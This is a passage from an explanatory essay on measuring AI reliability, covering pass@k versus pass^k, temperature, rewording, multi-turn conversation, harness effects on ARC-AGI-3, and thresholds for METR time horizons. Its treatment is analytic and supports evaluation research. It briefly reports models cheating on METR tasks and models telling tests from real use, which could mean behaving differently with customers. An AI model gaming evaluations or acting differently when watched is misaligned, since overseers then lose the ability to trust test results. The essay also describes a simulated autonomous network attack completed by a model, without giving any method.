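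In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software requests, models differ mostly in consistency. Nineteen models attempted 467 tasks five times each. The share of tasks a model solved at least once (pass@5) ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share it solved all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest pass@5 but only middling consistency. A low pass rate on a benchmark like this is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability to do the tasks, since it usually solves them within five attempts.

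Harder tasks can produce inconsistency in a different form. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 on all three runs. So a single success on one of these problems was a poor guide to whether the model would solve it again. (The three runs weren't a random selection, since the researchers chose one of them for its similarity to their main result.)

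Results on programming problems that need only a single reply look much more like model A's. In the LeetCode experiment, models passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of problems. GPT-4.1 can be compared directly with models A, B and C because its pass rate, 59.6%, was close to theirs. It passed 47.5% of the problems on all five runs, whereas A would have passed 60%, C about 30%, and B about 8%. For GPT-4.1 on these problems, the repeated sampling reading is closer to the truth than the stochastic subject reading, in the sense that most of the variation is between problems and little is between runs of the same problem.

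The contrast with τ-bench may be partly due to task length. A customer service task has many steps, and a small difference early on can change everything that follows, whereas a LeetCode attempt is a single program. Temperature matters too. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 for most models, and caution that their results may not hold at higher temperatures.

### Moving failures from attempts to tasks

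Lowering the temperature can turn failures that vary between attempts into failures on particular questions, without making the model any better. Miller imagines a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of choosing the right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it finds more probable. Every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the model fails the same questions every time. The expected score stays at 50%, but the variance between attempts at the same question disappears and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In other cases the average score changes as well, so Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores.

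Wang found the same kind of shift in real comparisons between models. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, at a temperature of 0.2 most of the noise in the difference between two models' scores came from the choice of questions, while at 0.8 most came from differences between runs. The total noise was similar at both temperatures. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that a model's success probabilities on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score. This distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. For a model that scores 60%, it gives a variance of 0.12 between questions and 0.12 within them, a pass^8 of about 29% and a pass@8 of about 87%. A typical model at 60% would therefore be somewhat more consistent than C and far more consistent than B.

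*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to repeats, and leaves roughly a quarter unexplained by any factor in the design. The 1% doesn't mean that failures mostly belong to tasks, because it measures only how much the overall score differs from one pass through the benchmark to another. B would show almost no such difference, because its successes and failures on different items cancel out. Its variation from run to run would be counted in the unexplained part.

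### Whether newer models are more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend over time by testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks agents to browse the web and work with files, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. They did five runs per task and set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

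Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. With unlimited runs, A would score 1, B 0.04 and C 0.40. With only five, chance raises the expected scores of B and C to about 0.23 and 0.52, so the measure makes inconsistent models look somewhat better than they are.

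Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The newest ones weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, although their average success was much higher. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. They used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark and note that another might give different results.

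The leading models look more consistent on APIFlow-Bench. Their scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points between the average run and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 26.3. Opus 5 also solved far more Thinkingbox tasks on all 20 runs than Opus 4.6, which solved only 70. These results come from different tests from those of Rabanser and colleagues, so they don't refute the finding about GAIA, but they make it doubtful that leading models are inconsistent at everything or that smaller models are generally more consistent.

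A model that always fails is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone isn't a merit. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents work out the design of a circuit by experimenting on its pins, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max got nearly the same score on both runs of each task, but only because both scores were close to zero. GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks on both runs, and 7 when it also had guidance about the circuit's function.

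### Failures that come from the task itself

A model may fail a task on every run because the task itself is faulty. An item with a wrong answer key produces the same pattern that A shows on 40% of its items. Yao and colleagues looked for such faults when they built τ-bench. They ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and checked every task with a success rate at or near zero for mistakes and ambiguities. The airline tasks still contained many errors, and Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 because other researchers had found faults in the remaining 24.

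Repeated runs can show that a failure is persistent, but someone has to read the task and the model's attempts to find out why. A persistent success needs a similar check. A model that succeeds in all 20 runs of a Thinkingbox task might still fail if someone worded the task differently, because every run uses the same wording.

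## Whether success carries over to other wordings, tools and settings

Suppose a model solves a contest problem on all 20 runs when the question begins "Find the number of ways", and fails on all 20 when it begins "In how many ways can". An evaluator who used only one of these wordings would conclude either that the model solves the problem every time or that it can't solve it at all, depending on the wording.

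Running a model repeatedly on an identical input varies little besides the random draws, so it can't show how much a success depends on the wording, the tools or the surrounding software. A learner driver could drive the same wide, empty road a hundred times without a mistake and still fail on a narrow one. Inconsistent results on an identical input also don't show that success depends on the wording. A model that solves every item with probability 0.6 might do equally well in any wording, although nobody could predict whether it would solve a given item on its next run.

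### One wording per question

Most benchmarks word each question in only one way. Jo and Wilson argue that such a benchmark can't separate a model's ability from the effect of the wording. More runs measure only the sum of the model's true score on the item and the shift due to wording. If a model solves the geometry problem on 40% of a thousand runs, its true score could be 0.4 with a neutral wording, or 0.6 with an awkward wording that lowers its pass rate by 0.2.

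Testing more questions would help if the shifts cancelled out across the benchmark. Jo and Wilson doubt that they do, because the same people usually write all the questions and have habits of style. More complicated theories of capability have the same problem. In item response theory, awkward wording makes a question look harder, and in a skill-mastery model it can look like a missing skill.

One remedy is to ask each question in several wordings, on the assumption that the changes in score caused by wording average to zero over all the ways people would naturally ask it. This assumption in effect defines the true score as the model's average success over natural wordings. But nobody has a list of natural wordings. If a language model writes the variants and makes them all tidier than real users' questions, the average will be biased however many variants there are.

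Jo and Wilson tested rewordings on their seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took four tasks from LMEntry, a set of elementary questions about words, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they drew 20 variants from a pool of about 150 formats written by people and a language model, and they shuffled any answer options. For example, "Which word has more letters, 'fit' or 'rice'?" became "Which of the two words, 'rice' or 'fit', is longer?" They compared the results with 20 runs of the original wording.

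Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the variants by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. On a rhyming task, a Llama model scored lower on the original wording than across the variants, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher, so no single correction would fix the scores. Rankings also changed. On questions about causation, smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored higher than larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but lower across the variants.

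It is hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. One sample question in Jo and Wilson is whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version replaces "beer" with "bear", so both answers are right. This may be a misprint, but if it was in the test, some of the apparent effect of wording came from asking a different question.

They also report that a model's result on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 points from one wording to another. That probably overstates the effect of wording, because they seem to have run each wording only once, making every result either 0% or 100%. If so, a model with a 50% chance of success on every wording would show an average deviation of about 50 points by chance alone.

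The variance formula from the previous section can be extended to show what each design reveals. Suppose an evaluator draws n items, writes V wordings of each, and runs each wording K times. If σ_v² is the variance between wordings of the same item, then

Var(score) = (σ_b² + σ_v²/V + σ_w²/(VK)) / n

Suppose the variances are 0.09 between items, 0.05 between wordings and 0.10 between runs. With 100 items, running one wording 20 times gives a standard error of 3.8 points, while running 20 wordings once each gives 3.1 points with the same number of runs. Jo and Wilson therefore advise evaluators to spend their runs on new wordings. To find out whether a model is sensitive to wording, though, an evaluator needs at least two runs per wording to separate the variance between wordings from the variance between runs. The formula also requires the shifts on different items to be independent, which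 they would not be if the wordings shared a style across items.

Larger models seem less sensitive to rewording. Jo and Wilson gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini five rewordings of each question in two sets. Scores differed by at most about 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat more for graduate-level science. They call this a preliminary probe, and both models are well behind the current leaders.

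### One message or several

People often explain what they want a little at a time, whereas benchmark prompts usually contain the whole task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. (He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.) In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

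In this way, they divided about 600 tasks from six areas, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. Another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Fifteen models attempted every task ten times in each of three forms: the original, the pieces listed together in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. The second form is a control for wording, because scores would drop there too if rewording alone caused a fall.

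They hardly did. Scores for the listed pieces averaged 95.1% of the originals, but spreading the same pieces over a conversation cut scores by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's results on the four areas with pass-or-fail scoring were typical:

| Area | Original, one message | Pieces in one message | Pieces over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
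| Commands to other software | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| School mathematics | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

Laban and colleagues divide the fall into lost aptitude and lost reliability, and conclude that most of it is lost reliability. They define a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, roughly its performance on a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the original form to the conversation, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score on a good run dropped from 82 to 71 points, and its score on a bad run from 68 to 24.

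The way aptitude is measured makes this conclusion more likely. When runs either pass or fail, the usual way of calculating percentiles gives a model full aptitude on a task once it succeeds twice in ten runs. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 50% on every task, its aptitude would stay at about 99 points, while its unreliability would rise from about 12 points to about 98. The models in the experiment could often still do the tasks in conversation, in the sense that Austin's golfer can hole his putt, but a model can have high aptitude and still fail half the time.

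The conversations suggested some causes. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, guessed the rest, and then relied too much on their own earlier answers. A model given only the rate and the target might say that Jay needs three hours, then try to patch that answer when told about the melting. Even with the temperature set to zero, good and bad runs differed by about 30 points.

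The conversations were with a simulated user. In a revised version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) call the experiment a controlled stress test and say that it doesn't directly measure how models behave with real users. They expect models to do worse in real conversations, because the simulated user always supplied all the necessary information eventually. The scoring also favored the conversations, since a model got credit for its best answer at any point and so had several attempts, compared with one in the single-message version.

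Newer models do only slightly better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. (The headline presents 33% as a maximum, but the article compares it with the earlier average.)

Other recent tests are harder to compare. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on users' opening requests and 68.6% on their second follow-ups. The researchers caution that this drop doesn't isolate the effect of depending on earlier conversation, because the grading model wasn't given the tool results from earlier requests. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), switching on reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points. Laban and colleagues had found that two reasoning models lost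 about as much as the others when moving from a single message to a conversation. Both results can be true, because reasoning can raise a model's scores in both settings without shrinking the percentage drop between them.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A change of software can matter even more than a change of wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, players get no instructions and have to work out the rules by experimenting, then use what they learn on one level to play the next. A language model can only play through a program called a harness, which passes it each state of the game, carries out the moves it chooses, and controls how much of the past it can see.

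On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that produced them. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

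The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one, so the gain didn't come from spending more on computation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

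In Vihvelin's terms, two copies of Astra in different harnesses have the same narrow, internal abilities, and the two scores describe the wide abilities of two larger systems. Neither score is for the model alone, because Astra couldn't make a move without a harness. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators count whatever they always hold fixed as part of the model. On that view, 99.9% is the relevant figure for a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software, and 62.7% is more relevant to someone planning to run several companies' models in one simple program. ARC Prize similarly says the harnesses are for answering different evaluation questions, and reports the results separately.

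TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

Even so, using the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores because the model had settled open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI let Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history, its scores tripled. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A harness that discards reasoning may handicap a model trained to rely on it more than a model trained without it.

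The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that when people and image-recognition systems perform differently, the cause may be superficial constraints that apply to only one side. A fair comparison has to equalise those constraints before anyone infers a difference in competence. People who play ARC-AGI-3 remember their own thinking from one move to the next, whereas models in the standard harness keep none of their earlier thinking except what they put in notes.

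But the games may be partly meant to test memory, including whether a model can carry a lesson from one level to the next. If so, a harness that organises the model's memory does part of the task for it. The adapter preserves the model's own work, though, not hints about the games, so the advantage is like that of a student who may keep her own rough notes during an exam.

### A local ability, or a global one that conditions obscure

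Swings like these could mean that the model has only a narrow ability, which works when the whole task arrives in one message or when the model has the right software around it. They could also mean that it has a more general ability that unfavourable conditions hide, as bad light can hide an expert's ability to recognise Ming vases. The scores fit both interpretations, so evaluators need further experiments to choose between them.

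One check is to restore only what the unfavourable condition took away. Laban and colleagues did this for tasks given in pieces over several messages, by adding a last message that repeated all the pieces. On the four pass-or-fail areas, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when the same pieces came in a single opening message. Missing information therefore explains only part of the loss. The rest seems to come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. GPT-4o could still solve most of these problems when they were fully stated in a fresh conversation, but it seems to be weak at recovering from a false start, which is a different ability.

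Training can also help distinguish the two interpretations if it teaches a model how to behave in a setting without teaching it the answers. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small Llama model to wait until it had the whole task, then answer as it would if the task had come in a single message. Its accuracy in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. GPT-4o-mini supplied the examples of waiting in the main experiment, but examples from the Llama model itself raised accuracy almost as much, to 70.1%. This suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems it had been failing. But its users had the untrained model, and the result doesn't show that it could solve those problems in conversation.

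When several conditions change at once, researchers can vary them separately. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) compares plain problems with problems inside a dialogue. It also tests plain problems spread over several turns, dialogues squeezed into one turn, and dialogues without tools. Researchers could do the same for Astra with four harnesses: one that preserves hidden reasoning, one that condenses the conversation, one that does both and one that does neither. If condensing alone brought the score close to 99.9%, Astra's reasoning between moves would matter much less than its access to its own history.

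A further experiment would run other models, including some weak ones, in the same harness. If a weak model also scored near 100%, the harness would account for most of the score, whereas if only strong models gained, it would more likely be drawing on abilities they already had. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, provides slight evidence on this. It claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, against an official 30.16%. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Opus 5 is not a weak model. Any repeat of the test should also use games made after the harness is final, in case its designers had adjusted it to the old ones.

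People could also be tested under the models' constraints, starting each move with no memory of the game except their own notes. If their scores fell as sharply as Astra's, a low score in the standard harness would be poor evidence that a model can't work out the rules of a game. If they still scored well, it would be reasonable to think that Astra lacks a skill people have, perhaps knowing what to write down.

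All these experiments are tests, and evaluators can't easily vary that condition. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model might therefore succeed with every wording and harness an evaluator tries but still behave differently with customers. A company could check for this by mixing test items into ordinary requests, in the same product and format, and comparing the results with those from its usual tests.

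## How much reliability an ability claim requires

Suppose an evaluator has tested a model with many wordings, tools and settings, and in all of them it solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of attempts. Two people who know this can still disagree about whether the model can solve such problems. One might think it obviously can, because it has solved hundreds of them, while the other thinks it can't, because it usually fails. More testing won't settle this, because they disagree about how often a model has to succeed before we say it has the ability.

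### Once, usually, or often enough for the purpose

Someone may think that one success is enough to show an ability. This view is most convincing when the success is unlikely to be luck and remains useful afterwards. Suppose a model proves an open conjecture on one attempt in a hundred. Nobody produces a long, correct proof by guessing, and mathematicians can keep the proof because the 99 failures don't make it less valid. The view is much weaker for tasks where a guess can succeed, such as Kenny's attempts to spell "seize".

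The second person may think that success has to be more likely than failure. People often ask what someone can do because they are thinking of relying on her, and above 50% relying on her is more likely to work than not. It is also the right bar when a failure costs as much as a success gains. If a success is worth B and a failure costs L, an attempt with a chance p of success pays off on average when

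pB > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (B + L)

When B and L are equal, the required chance of success is 50%. They often differ, which is the best argument for a third position, that the required chance depends on what the claim is for. If a failure loses a ninth of what a success gains, a 10% chance is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. If a failure loses 99 times what a success gains, the chance has to be above 99%. Jaster similarly holds that the sufficient proportion of successes depends on context.

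The problem with this position is that payoffs seem irrelevant to whether someone has an ability. If someone offered Susie, the child with the darts, a million pounds for a bullseye, she should throw, but the offer wouldn't make her any better at darts.

### Thirty attempts and thirty steps

How useful a given success rate is depends heavily on whether someone can check the results. Suppose a programmer has a model that writes a correct program on 10% of attempts, and tests that cheaply and accurately pick out the correct ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 is

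1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose an agent has to carry out 30 steps in a row, with nobody checking its work, and gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets them all right is

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

So the programmer, whose model usually fails, is more likely to get what she wants than the agent's user, whose model almost never fails on any one step. To finish all 30 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.97% of the time. Small differences between agents also grow over a long task, since an agent that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would finish only 40% of the time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, suggests that long tasks may therefore separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than short tasks do.

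Checking would help the agent too. If an accurate check followed every step and the agent could retry a failed step once, its chance of finishing would rise to about 99.7%, assuming independent retries. An inaccurate checker is much less useful. If 5% of wrong programs also pass the programmer's tests, about 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones pass out of 1,000 attempts. Only 69% of the programs that pass work, and running the model more often doesn't change that share.

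Both of the original figures assume independence. The table shows how far they could move if the average rates stayed the same.

| | Independent | Failures coincide as much as possible | Failures coincide as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 30 attempts, 10% each | 96% | 10% | 100% |
| Success on all 30 steps, 99% each | 74% | 99% | 70% |

The 10% figure applies to a model that always fails the same tasks, and most real models fall somewhere between that and a model that is equally likely to fail on any task. A model that solves half the tasks with probability 0.2 per attempt and can't solve the others still averages 10%, but 30 attempts at a randomly chosen task produce at least one success only about half the time.

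An agent completes the chain of steps more often when its failures fall in the same runs, because fewer runs then contain a failure. However, a 99% success rate measured on separate steps may not hold late in a long task. If the accumulated history reduced the rate to 95% on the last ten steps, the agent would finish only 49% of the time.

### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement that uses a 50% threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete.

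METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. If t is the length of a task and h the model's 50% horizon,

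P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, and it should complete eight-hour tasks 20% of the time. With a β of 0.6, the curve would be flatter, and the 80% horizon would be only about 12 minutes.

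A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, giving it 30 attempts at a task from this group and checking each one would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to about 67%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, 30 attempts would raise it to almost 100%.

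The two thresholds give very different impressions of the same model:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 53 minutes | roughly 50 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | about 16 hours or more | about 4 hours |

By a 50% bar, Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks of nearly five hours, but by an 80% bar even Mythos Preview cannot, though it is much stronger than Opus 4.5 by either standard. The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, who read it off METR's 80% chart. The 50-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was a little over an hour, or about 1.4 times that of Opus 4.5.

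### How well the horizons are known

None of these figures is precise. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Later that month, METR used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, then lowered it to 4 hours 53 minutes in March after correcting a statistical mistake. The larger set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them. METR also warns on its results page that values above 16 hours are unreliable, so the Mythos Preview figure is best read as a lower bound.

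The same two numbers, h and β, determine both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. When METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and removing them made it steeper. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The true gap between the two horizons may therefore be smaller than the published one.

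Doubling a task's length also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, though difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. A small improvement in a model could therefore raise its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

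Errors in the human times affect individual time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum analysis, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

Newer models have made the figures harder to interpret. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Newsroom America reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks requiring judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models never succeeded at this task, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the result.

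### A simulated network attack

A low threshold is easiest to defend for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

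A company couldn't sell a service that finishes three jobs in ten. But AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own, once someone had given it network access. Three successes make that conclusion reasonable, because a model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck, and an attacker who fails can try again or choose another target. If attempts were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time. The victim also suffers most of the harm from a successful attack, so a low success rate can be enough to justify precautions.

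With a 50% threshold, AISI would have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the simulation in April but could in May, although the evidence for any change was weak. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts each would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The April result was enough reason to warn the owners of weakly defended networks, whatever the exact rate.

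The chance of success over repeated attempts is harder to calculate for real attacks than for the simulation. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close off access, making later attempts on the same network less likely to succeed. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

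To track progress over time, AISI uses a much higher bar. It estimates the length of shorter, self-contained cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each estimated at more than eight hours, on every attempt. Yet it finished the 32-step simulation only some of the time, even with a much larger computing budget. Having to complete so many steps in a row may be part of the reason. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 96.3% success rate per step would give a 30% chance of finishing the simulation, and 98.4% would give a 60% chance.

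### Is 50% arbitrary?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the attention that METR's chart for a 50% success rate receives. Some commentators had worried that Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Marcus replies that this is true only at the arbitrary 50% rate, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and thinks a chart that requires only 50% success doesn't address it.

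A reader's comment below his essay partly accepts this. The reader argues that 50% success on long tasks is extremely valuable if a person checks the output before anyone uses it, because that person can keep the good results and discard the rest. The reader adds that the same success rate would be a disaster if the output went straight to a customer. This argument defends the 50% figure only for checked output, and checking a long piece of software can itself take hours.

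There is also a statistical reason to use a 50% horizon, which can still be measured when a few tasks are faulty. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its January set contained in total. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

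That explains why METR reports the 50% figure, but not why a customer should care about it. METR warns that a model's time horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to an AI, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are alike. Marcus is right that nobody has the data to confirm this at 95% or 99%.

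Requiring the same reliability at every task length may also be unfair to models on long tasks, since people presumably fail more often as tasks get longer. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that this requirement probably understates how fast models are approaching human performance, and argues for comparing models with people instead.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold. Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate that their models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Both estimates are far below the four hours he gives for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, even though the company data are more recent.

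OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The agents can do all three kinds of work if an ability claim requires only one success, only the monitoring if it requires a 50% success rate, and none of the three if it requires 80%.

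### Who sets the threshold

No single success rate works as the threshold for every ability. A threshold of 50% would exclude professional baseball hitters, and one low enough to include them would also include a typist who gets only a third of her words right. This makes it hard to fix a threshold independently of anyone's purposes, which might seem necessary if an ability shouldn't depend on who is talking about it. A model doesn't change, for example, when a hospital raises the success rate it requires for checking prescriptions from 95% to 99%.

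A better explanation is that the success rate is a property of the model, while the threshold depends on what is being claimed about it. Similarly, a man of 180 centimetres may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but his height is the same in both cases. When the hospital raises its requirement, it is asking whether the same model meets a stricter description.

This doesn't make every threshold acceptable. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, but that isn't an ability to answer the questions, whatever our purpose. Something about the model has to make success more likely than chance. Similarly, the million pounds changes whether Susie should throw but not how well she aims. Payoffs can determine how much reliability we need, but only if there is already some ability.

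Above that minimum, the two people who disagreed about the model with a 30% success rate may both be right. The first may want to run it many times and check the results, while the second may want to let it work unsupervised. If they each state their intended use, they can agree that the model is good enough for the first use and not for the second, and there seems to be no further fact about its abilities left to dispute.

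## What evaluation reports should say about reliability

To judge whether a model is reliable enough for their own purpose, readers need the evaluator to publish the pass rate, how precise it is, how refusals were counted, and whether the model keeps failing the same tasks.

### What companies publish

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card or model card describing how it tested the model. In documents from 2026, companies counted runs in quite different ways, sometimes within a few lines of each other. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports pass@8 on a condensed matter physics benchmark, so one correct answer in eight runs is enough. For nine chemistry olympiad problems, it reports averages over eight runs. Someone who compared the two scores could easily think the model was better at physics when only the counting rule had changed.

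Reporting both the first-attempt pass rate and the pass rate within several attempts on the same benchmark is more informative. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* does this for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. With three more attempts, Astra solved about 93% of the tasks it had failed at first, but Sol solved only about 29%. Most of Sol's failures therefore seem to depend on the particular task more than on chance.

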